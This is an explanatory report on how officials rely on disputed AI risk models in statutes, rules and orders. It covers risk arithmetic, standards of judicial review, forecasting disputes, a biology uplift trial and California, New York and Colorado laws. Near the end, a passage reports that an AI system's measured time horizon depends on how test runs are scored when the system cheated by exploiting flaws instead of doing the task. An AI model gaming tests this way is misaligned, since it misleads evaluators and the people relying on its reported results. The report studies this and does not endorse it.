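# How officials may rely on disputed AI risk models in legislation and rulemaking

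## What does it mean for an official to cite an AI risk model?

An AI risk model is an explicit chain of assumptions, with or without numbers, that leads from what an AI system can do to the likelihood and size of a harm. Legislators, ministers and regulators rely on these models when they write rules for the companies that build the most capable systems, mainly because they have few past accidents to count. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) reports little data on harms directly attributable to AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, urges policymakers to treat prediction, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside harms that have already happened. It also acknowledges that experts disagree about how probable the severe harms are.

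The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, both call for assessments of large-scale risk but leave the method largely open, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Companies that sign the AI Act's Code of Practice commit to using "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what those are. The meaning of "risk model" also varies by field. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that people in finance expect a risk model to be mathematical, while people who work on AI put less weight on numbers. A "threat model" is a risk model that includes an adversary, such as a criminal or a terrorist.

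### From capability to harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) splits risk modeling into building a scenario, which traces the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe it is. A simple scenario has five steps. An AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in company networks (capability). The developer sells it through an online service (access). Criminals use it to attack companies (attempt). Some of them get in (success). The victims lose money (harm).

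Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn a chain of this kind into arithmetic. For each type of attack they multiply three quantities:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this once for a world without AI assistance and once for a world with it, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Access is a multiplier. It equals 1 when anyone can use the system through a public online service, is below 1 when the developer vets its customers, and can exceed 1 when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and modify a copy.

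Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. Expected harm is $100 million. With AI they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, so expected harm is $225 million, of which AI has added $125 million. If the developer vets its customers and the multiplier drops to 0.2, the addition is $25 million. A sceptic might accept the extra attempts but deny that AI improves the odds of success. Changing that one number cuts the addition for the public service from $125 million to $50 million.

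An attacker must get through several stages in turn, so the probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities at each stage. Five stages with a 60% chance each give about an 8% chance overall, while five with a 70% chance each give about 17%. Small disagreements about uplift (how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task) therefore lead to larger disagreements about the overall probability.

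The choice of baseline matters as much. Anterola and colleagues assume that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a figure Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. Two officials who agreed on the percentage by which AI worsens cybercrime could still differ about thirtyfold in dollars if they started from these two figures. Anterola and colleagues say that their other inputs, such as success probabilities and access multipliers, are illustrative values they chose themselves. They decline to give a number for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin.

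### Four claims that officials run together

An official who says that "AI increases the risk of a cyberattack" may be relying on a measured capability, a forecast, an expert's probability estimate or a scenario. These need different kinds of support, and critics would challenge them in different ways.

A measured capability is a test result, such as a score on a cyber range, a mock corporate network where testers count how many steps of an attack an AI agent completes. Anterola and colleagues use results from a 32-step range, which they call the best public proxy available, but they warn that it does not directly estimate how often real crimes succeed. Touzet and colleagues make the general point that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. Murray and colleagues find the same gap in AI companies' published safety frameworks, whose thresholds depend on what a system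 can do but not on who would use it or against whom.

Later events can contradict a forecast. Murray and colleagues observe that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, anyone can see that the model needs a review. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. Legal definitions can also contain forecasts. California's SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and any later model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The drafters expected better algorithms to soon make the fixed number obsolete.

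An expert's probability is a judgement, usually made because data are missing. Researchers collect such judgements through expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which specialists give estimates, often compare them, and revise. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes one such exercise by Murray and colleagues. Cybersecurity specialists read the description of a hacking task, assumed that it was the hardest one an AI system could solve, and estimated the chance that somebody with that system would develop working malware. They made this estimate against a baseline of 25% for somebody with no AI help. Nobody had watched anyone write malware, so the result is a judgement even though it looks like a measurement. The paper also reports an attempt to replace the specialists with panels of five simulated experts, each played by a language model. The panels came close to the human medians on probabilities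 but differed on counts, such as the number of attackers. An official who cites "an expert panel" would do well to check who its members were, including whether they were people or language models.

A scenario describes how harm could come about, but not how often. Chin draws these pathways as flowcharts. Officials can cite a scenario to rebut the objection that a harm is impossible, and regulators can use it to see where in the chain of events to intervene. As Touzet and colleagues note, they can't use it to weigh risk against cost until someone attaches likelihoods to it.

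### Statutes, rules and orders

Claims of this kind do legal work in three places, and the official who relies on them answers to a different test in each.

A legislature can write a risk model into a statute, either in the findings, which are the statements of fact with which legislators explain a law, or in the thresholds that decide whom the law covers. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by its outcome: death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers also use compute thresholds, which treat a model as potentially dangerous if its training used more than a set amount of computation. The EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy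 for risk. A legislator who adopts a compute threshold therefore assumes that more compute means more capability and that more capability means more risk.

An agency can rely on the same claims in a rule. Rulemaking is how an agency issues binding rules under powers a legislature gave it. US federal agencies follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which defines a rule as an agency statement with "future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). The Act does not count Congress as an agency, so its requirements for agencies do not bind Congress. A US court normally judges an agency's decision on the administrative record, which consists of the documents the agency had before it when it decided. A Ninth Circuit guide to standards of review adds that the court considers only the grounds the agency invoked when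 it acted, so the agency's lawyers cannot later defend the decision with a better risk model.

Finally, an agency can issue an order against one company. In the federal Act, an order is a final decision in any matter other than rulemaking, including a decision to grant or refuse a licence. An agency may use one to prohibit conduct, seize property or impose a fine where a statute allows it. The EU has a near equivalent, in which the European Commission may decide that a particular AI model poses systemic risk even if its training fell below the compute threshold. (A US president's executive order is different because it instructs the government's own departments.) A claim that is good enough for a general rule may not be enough to support an order, since the agency must show something about the particular company's system rather than about AI systems in general.

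Putting a number in a rule rather than a statute involves a trade-off. Agencies can draw on deeper expertise and can update a number faster than a legislature can amend a law. But opponents have more legal grounds to challenge a rule than a statute, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. The final version of SB 1047 used both approaches. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have reset the compute threshold, but only a new statute could have changed the accompanying $100 million training-cost floor.

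The table shows who makes each decision in the United States and who reviews it. The first two tests come from constitutional law, and the others come from section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, in the United States Code's *Scope of review* (2011). The plain wording of the substantial evidence test comes from Ballotpedia.

| Standard of review | Who decides, and in what form | What the court asks | Who reviews |
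|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A legislature, in an ordinary statute | Could any plausible reason support this law? | Federal or state courts |
| Heightened scrutiny | A legislature, in a statute that burdens a protected right such as speech | Has the government supported its claim of harm with evidence? | Federal or state courts |
| Arbitrary or capricious | A federal agency, in a rule or order without a formal hearing | Did the agency consider the relevant factors and avoid a clear error of judgement? | Federal courts |
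| Substantial evidence | A federal agency, in a rule or order after a formal hearing | Could a reasonable mind accept this evidence as adequate? | Federal courts |
| De novo ("afresh") | A federal agency, on what its statute means | What does the law mean, whatever the agency thinks? | Federal courts |

The boundaries between the rows are not strict. Niesel writes in *Arbitrary and Capricious x Artificial Intelligence* that most courts now see little practical difference between the arbitrary-or-capricious and substantial-evidence tests. Congress can also assign the substantial-evidence test in a separate statute, as it did for workplace safety standards. Constitutional tests also apply to agency rules that burden a protected right.

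### How much evidence, and how close a look

An evidential standard sets how much support, and of what kind, a factual claim needs before an official may base a legal decision on it. A standard of review sets how closely a judge examines that decision afterwards.

Lawyers themselves confuse these terms, often enough that the National Law Review (2014) welcomed a Nevada Supreme Court opinion that distinguished them in a dispute over a chiropractors' licensing board. One reason is that standards of review do not share a common scale. *Standard of Review (state and Federal)*, a primer for practitioners, contrasts them with the burden of proof, which lawyers can always express as a quantity of evidence. Among standards of review, "substantial evidence" also sounds like a quantity, but "de novo" describes a point of view, and "arbitrary or capricious" describes something closer to an impression.

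An official must meet the statute's standard of evidence even when a court defers to the official's judgment. Suppose a statute lets an agency restrict an AI system only if serious harm is more likely than not. The agency's staff study the evidence and put the chance at 60%, while a judge reading the same studies would have put it at 40%. The restriction can survive under the arbitrary-or-capricious test, because the judge does not substitute her estimate for the agency's. If the staff had put the chance at 10%, the agency would lose even before a deferential judge, because its own estimate would not meet the statute's standard.

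Evidential standards apply to findings of fact, but much of what an official does with a risk model is not fact-finding. "Attackers with this system succeeded in 30 of 100 trials" is a finding. "A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is too high" is a policy choice that no experiment could settle. The difficult cases fall between the two, when the data are insufficient and someone must choose an assumption. If a regulator added a number to the biological-weapons model that Anterola and colleagues left without numbers, that number would look like a finding but would largely be a choice about how cautious to be.

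US courts faced this problem in the 1970s. In *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), a challenge to federal limits on asbestos dust, Judge McGowan of the D.C. Circuit wrote that explicit factual findings are not possible on some questions, and that a decision on them is essentially a prediction based on legislative judgement. A later court quoted him in *Society of Plastics Industry* and called the traditional substantial-evidence test "almost impossible of application" to such decisions.

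It matters who decides how to resolve scientific doubt. When a federal trial judge had to rule on the Reserve Mining Company's discharges, medicine could not yet measure the danger to public health, and he apparently resolved every doubt in favour of safety. The appeals court objected to a judge making that choice, calling it "a legislative policy judgment, not a judicial one" in a passage that the Environmental Law Reporter (1975) quotes. Critics rightly took their complaint to Congress, where they sought a reversal of the burden of proof.

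### Why "experts disagree" does not decide a case

Opponents of an AI rule will often be able to show that qualified people reject the risk model behind it, but that alone does not make the rule unlawful. A court reviewing an agency's rule asks whether the official was entitled to choose among the experts and has explained the choice.

In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), for example, environmental groups wanted the Army Corps of Engineers to revise its impact study for a dam in Oregon. A memorandum by two state biologists suggested that the dam would harm fishing downstream, and a soil survey suggested that the water would be muddier than the Corps had predicted. Experts inside and outside the Corps discounted both documents. The Ninth Circuit thought the new information was probably accurate and sided with the groups, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that an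 agency may rely on the "reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts" even if a judge would find the other side more persuasive.

The permission applies only if the opinions are reasonable and the experts qualified, and according to the case summary in AASHTO's *Case Law Details*, the Court refused to "automatically defer". The trial judge had also excused the Corps from a worst-case analysis because its mathematical models were state of the art. An AI regulator lacks that advantage because, as Jackson and colleagues found, there is no agreement on what counts as state of the art in AI risk modelling. A regulator who picks one AI risk model over another will have to defend the method as well as the result.

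The groups in *Marsh* also argued that the dispute was about the legal meaning of the word "significant", on which the Corps would deserve no deference. The justices deferred largely because they saw a factual dispute that called for technical expertise. Litigants will probably fight over the same distinction in AI cases. A judge will mostly defer to the agency on technical questions, such as whether a chatbot raises a novice's odds of breaking into a network, but will decide questions of law herself, such as whether a statute's billion-dollar threshold covers a year of small thefts or only a single incident.

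## What do experts dispute about AI risk models?

Experts who agree on how an AI-assisted harm would unfold can still dispute nearly every number in a model of it. They may also disagree about how to combine the numbers and whether a laboratory test reveals much about what criminals will do. Each objection applies to a particular part of a model, so this section begins by describing one model's parts.

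### A ransomware model, step by step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime. One covers ransomware attacks on medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal a firm's data, encrypt its computers and demand payment. The modeled attackers are crews of about ten people with roughly $1 million in funding.

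The modellers began with the yearly damage in a world without AI. They assumed that about 700 criminals or groups rent ransomware from larger gangs, judged that about 200 of these were crews of the right size, and narrowed that to 10 crews that fit the scenario, with a range of 1 to 40. They gave each crew 200 attempts a year. For the chance of success they took the stages of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and assigned each stage a probability. A crew has a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, for instance, and a 65% chance of then spreading to other machines. All the stages together come to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, so:

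10 crews × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Setting a baseline takes a lot of judgement even for a common crime, as the ransom figure shows. The modellers assumed that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. They got the $550,000 by taking a survey's average payment of $106,000 for firms of this size and scaling it up by the ratio of mean to median in an earlier survey. In another survey, which covered companies of all sizes and perhaps only their worst incidents, 56% of victims paid. Using that rate would nearly double the ransom part of the loss.

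In the second stage, the modellers added AI, assuming that criminals had unrestricted use of the best system of late 2025. They collected estimates of each factor much as in the malware exercise, using tasks from two benchmarks (standard sets of hacking exercises). Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached gave estimates for the ransomware scenario, and five simulated experts gave estimates for every scenario. A computer then drew a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplied the values together, and repeated this 100,000 times to produce a spread of possible losses.

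With the simulated experts, 90% of the results for the ransomware scenario fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a roughly two hundredfold range. The most likely value was $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million baseline, though the two aren't directly comparable because the modellers calculated the baseline by simple multiplication. The increase that Murray and colleagues report is in the mean, which a few very expensive outcomes pull upwards, so an opponent of a rule could quote the most likely value and a supporter could quote the mean from the same model. The human specialists expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large.

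Murray and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their model. Neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so they matched that step to the set of exercises that includes some cryptography. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a system that could solve a harder exercise, even though the model assumed it could solve the easier ones too. Defenders in the model do not respond to the new attacks. For these reasons, Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first.

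Other researchers set up the problem differently. In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues describe two other approaches. Rodriguez and others measure how much AI reduces the cost of an attack's most expensive steps, and Wisakanto and others sort likelihoods into broad bands instead of giving precise probabilities. An official who adopts one of these models therefore takes a side on what is worth measuring.

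### Probabilities without a track record

Human extinction, the largest harm in the AI debate, has no record comparable to the victims, payments and police reports that ransomware gangs leave behind. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. They consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

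A forecaster could estimate AI risk by counting similar past events, as insurers do when they price a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call the set of similar events a reference class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

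A forecaster could also calculate risk from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size rises, and can work out from physics how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. The main unknowns with AI are technical progress and how people govern it, and nobody has a validated theory of either.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to past successes. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why that defence doesn't help with rare events. Two forecasters predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does the same but never reports less than 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Their forecasts differ only about one time in a hundred, and those differences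 barely affect their scores. If the floor is ε, the gap between their average scores is roughly proportional to ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule, while the random noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Telling the two apart therefore takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million when ε is 1%. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about a trillion.

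The errors are also skewed toward overestimating risk. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who overstates a rare risk is penalized very little. An unsure forecaster therefore has reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect selection bias too, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting.

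Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone makes forecasts, including people who call a risk "negligible", and that a number at least makes the claim clear. The criticism also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a claim about probability without a figure. The defenders add that changes in a forecast can be informative even when its level is doubtful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. They would also put less trust in the long-term forecasts of people who have been consistently wrong on short-term questions about AI.

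Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this for short-term questions. They support forecasting AI milestones because these occur often enough to score the forecasters, though they warn that the definitions can make a forecast meaningless. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in three subjects. Experts still dispute whether skill at forecasting milestones carries over to forecasting extinction. No one can test that directly, and the thought experiment suggests that a good general record would not settle the question.

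The critics' strongest objection applies mainly to extinction probabilities and is much weaker against a model like the one for ransomware. That model's baseline has a reference class, though the data are poor, and a few years of loss figures could contradict its predictions. An official who cites an extinction probability alongside a ransomware estimate is therefore relying on two quite different kinds of number.

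### How far apart the forecasters are

The best-known attempt to get forecasters to agree is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with training and a strong record in predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind, report that the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, with the middle half of specialists ranging from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and three quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or below. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many disagreements to basic differences of worldview that went beyond AI.

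The Institute's more recent panels have forecast when artificial general intelligence might arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines it as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly not physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

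In 2026, experts and superforecasters differed by about three years on when powerful AI might arrive, while in 2022 their estimates of extinction risk differed about eightfold. These figures suggest that the two groups can agree about timing and still disagree widely about what powerful AI would do. Legislators who want to act on a risk need estimates of those effects. The figures don't show that the groups have converged, because the questions were different and were probably put to different people.

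Readers also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own estimate of a 15% chance of AI catastrophe as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

### Which average?

When estimates differ this much, the method used to combine them can matter more than any new evidence. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) illustrates this with a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. The survey split the path to catastrophe from an out-of-control AI into six steps and asked for the probability of each, given the ones before. The average answers ranged from 57% (the system gains enough power to disempower humanity) to 97% (people have strong incentives to build such systems). Multiplying the six averages gives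 an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

Bates then combined the same answers differently. A computer picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the six together, repeating this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%. A geometric mean is calculated by multiplying numbers together and taking a root. Bates applies it to odds rather than probabilities, which makes little difference when the probabilities are small. About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and roughly 5% were at 50% or higher.

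The gap arises because the steps are multiplied together, so one low answer lowers the result more than high answers can raise it. Four steps at 60% and a fifth at 10% multiply to about 1.3%. Adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the total at 1.3%, and no probability can be higher than that sixth step's. The geometric mean gives these low results a lot of weight, while the ordinary mean gives more weight to the few high ones. For the same simulations, the ordinary mean is roughly in line with the central estimate of 15% published by the Future Fund, the philanthropic body whose essay contest Bates entered.

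Critics of the essay object that the geometric mean is the wrong summary for making decisions. Suppose a regulator licenses 100 AI systems, half with a 2% chance of causing a serious incident and half with a 40% chance, and can't tell which is which. The ordinary mean of the two probabilities is 21%, so the regulator should expect 21 incidents. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 10%, which would lead it to prepare for about half that many. The geometric mean has better support when the spread comes from several people judging the same question and one extreme answer should not dominate. Bates's survey results mix the two situations, so neither side has a decisive argument. Bates would rather officials look at the whole distribution and try to find out whether they are in a low-risk or a high-risk world.

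The models also differ in how they sample experts' answers. Bates draws the answer for each step from a different respondent, which breaks any link between one person's answers. Somebody who thinks AI systems will be hard to control may also think they will be hard to stop, and mixing the answers loses that pattern. In the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues draw all the factors from one expert at a time to preserve such links. Both procedures are arithmetically sound, but they can produce different spreads of results from the same answers.

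The survey is also limited because respondents understood the question about "alignment" in different ways, and Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% so that the calculation would work. Self-described experts were more worried than the other respondents, and their average answers multiplied to 29.6%. A legislator could truthfully attribute 1.6%, 18.7% or 29.6% to this survey.

### From a test score to a real harm

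Some disputes call for an experiment rather than better judgement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the most important experiment so far on biological risk, tested whether AI helps beginners do difficult laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either leading chatbots and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The chatbots ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

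Four of the 77 participants with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The chatbot group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and that gap was statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the chatbot group was ahead on 21. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most useful resource.

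The trial's failure to find a difference between the groups is weak evidence that there was none, because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to succeed, and a panel of specialists and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

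After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the data from all five tasks. It estimates that AI help multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (AI lowers the chance of success) to 2.62. The estimated probability that the effect is positive is about 85%. Hong and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory, and researchers generally treat an analysis chosen after the fact as weaker evidence than the main one they committed to in advance.

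An official who favours a rule can accurately quote the 85% and the 21 steps out of 22, and an opponent can just as accurately quote 5.2% against 6.6%. The trial makes a more than 2.6-fold improvement on a typical task unlikely, which is an upper bound that earlier debates lacked. But the bound applies only to the beginners, models and conditions in the trial.

Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Participants got the most recent model in the last week and GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. They had four hours of training in how to use chatbots, and heavier users did no better than light ones. Later models may make fewer errors, such as the wrong genetic sequences the chatbots often gave, and people get better at using them. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make a real project harder.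 A legislator in late 2026 can't use the trial to determine how much help current systems provide.

The expert panel expected AI help to more than double people's success rate at the workbench, but it did not. On AI capabilities, by contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts seem to have underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests and overestimated how much they would help people with practical work. An AI risk model that estimates harm from test scores relies on both judgements.

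### Small uplifts multiplied

A hypothetical project that requires five steps, each with a 25% chance of success without AI, would have about a 0.1% chance of succeeding overall. The table shows how that chance could change if the trial's estimate, or either end of its interval, applied to every step.

| Illustration: uplift at each step | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
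| None | 25% | About 0.1% |
| 1.4 times | 35% | About 0.5% |
| 0.74 times (low end) | 18.5% | About 0.02% |
| 2.62 times (high end) | 65.5% | About 12% |

A 1.4-fold uplift at each of the five steps makes the whole project about five times as likely to succeed. Using the low end of the interval at every step cuts the chance of success to less than a quarter of its original value, and using the high end raises it about 120-fold. The resulting range, 0.02% to 12%, is not a 95% interval for the project, since a project would rarely have the same extreme uplift at all five steps. But it shows how both sides can cite the same trial, one to call AI's contribution trivial and the other to call it alarming.

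The table assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds of success at the next, and that AI helps equally with each. Experts dispute both assumptions. If a quarter of would-be attackers were skilled enough to succeed at every step and the rest failed at every step, each step would still have a 25% success rate, but the project would have a 25% chance of success instead of 0.1%. If AI then raised the skilled share to 35%, the project would become 1.4 times as likely to succeed, compared with more than five times in the table.

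If the trial's typical uplift of 1.42 had compounded across the three central tasks, people with chatbots would have been about 2.9 times as likely as those without to complete all three. The statistical model, which accounts for differences in participants' skill, estimated 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate is too uncertain to rule much out, and the tasks differed from one another, but it doesn't support simply multiplying uplift across tasks.

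It is also risky to assume that AI helps an attacker equally at every step. In the ransomware exercise, the simulated experts thought AI could do little to help attackers against a company that keeps its backups offline or separates its networks properly. An attacker who gets excellent help with most steps can still fail at one where AI helps little.

Modellers can partly account for the dependence between steps. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has succeeded at the previous one. They still treat every step as a plain success or failure, so an attacker who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who gets in unnoticed. The same problem of dependence affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Murray and colleagues report that simple ways of combining the claims in a safety case often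 assume independence without good reason.

### A yardstick that moves

Most AI risk models begin with a measured capability, and even that measurement can vary widely with the scoring method. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

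Cheating here means passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. The time horizon is lower if such runs count as failures than if they count as successes. METR did not consider the June figures robust. It had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and only the lowest of the three figures is within that limit.

How to treat cheating depends on the harm a risk model describes. A system that fakes its results has failed if the risk model is about AI doing honest work for a biologist. If the risk model is about break-ins, finding a way around a test's rules may be the skill a regulator is worried about, though a system that cheats its own user could also be less useful to an attacker. An agency that cites "71 hours" in its reasoning takes a position on how to treat cheating, even if unintentionally. The highest and lowest figures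 differ by a factor of more than twenty.

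## What evidence have legislatures relied on when writing AI laws?

Legislators have mostly written AI laws without choosing among the disputed risk estimates. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the leading bill in Congress all specify how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but none gives the probability of such a harm. US legislatures can do this because courts review ordinary statutes only for a rational basis. The evidence that persuaded lawmakers appears in the findings they drafted, the expert advice they commissioned and the incidents they cited.

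### California's two attempts

SB 1047 opened with findings that future AI systems, without proper human control, could help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The findings cited no study, test or incident. The bill would still have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, and barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of one. Applying that rule would have required some estimate of the risk.

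Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, though he agreed in his veto message that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also refused to accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Such an analysis includes a forecast, so it would need more than past data.

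The same month, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead the study that became the California Report. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning of AI catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the argument that extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy.

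Policymakers in medicine often give priority to randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the science of AI, including the science of testing it, is too immature for AI policymakers to do the same. They accept any systematic analysis as evidence if it takes account of new research and the setting in which people use the technology. They cite the early internet to argue that initial design choices are hard to reverse. They use the examples of consumer products and energy to argue that regulators should draw on industry's expertise but verify its safety claims independently. They also cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

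The historical cases help a legislator decide how to regulate an industry that knows more than the state does, but they can't show that AI will be as harmful as the worst of those industries. The survey measures public concern rather than danger, though public concern is a reason to act in a democracy. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They acknowledge the disagreement about probabilities and conclude that California needs to govern AI anyway, partly through "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information needed for later rules. They take no position on any particular bill.

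Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its findings cite the working group that produced the report and state that "there is concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. That statement is hard to dispute because the concern plainly exists, but it establishes very little about the size of the risk. The law's duties are lighter than those in SB 1047, and it does not prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

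### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a form closer to SB 1047, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law drops the prohibition and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. In both states, the governor's objections led to a law that requires disclosure instead of limiting the risk a deployed model may pose.

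Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the main federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related laws. Legislators in Illinois and New York had been considering published safety protocols and annual outside audits since at least early 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

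Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, addressed a different harm by requiring developers and deployers of AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Researchers can measure that harm by comparing outcomes across groups, without forecasting what future systems will do. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis nonetheless signed a replacement that relies on notice. EPIC, a privacy group that supports stronger state rules, said the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado made the change before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the US Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

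Colorado's repeal therefore doesn't show whether the evidence for the 2024 act would have held up in court, but it does show that a law against a measurable harm can lose political support as easily as a law against a speculative one. If EPIC's description is right, the state also gave up some of the testing that would have shown how common the discrimination is.

### Compute thresholds in place of a risk estimate

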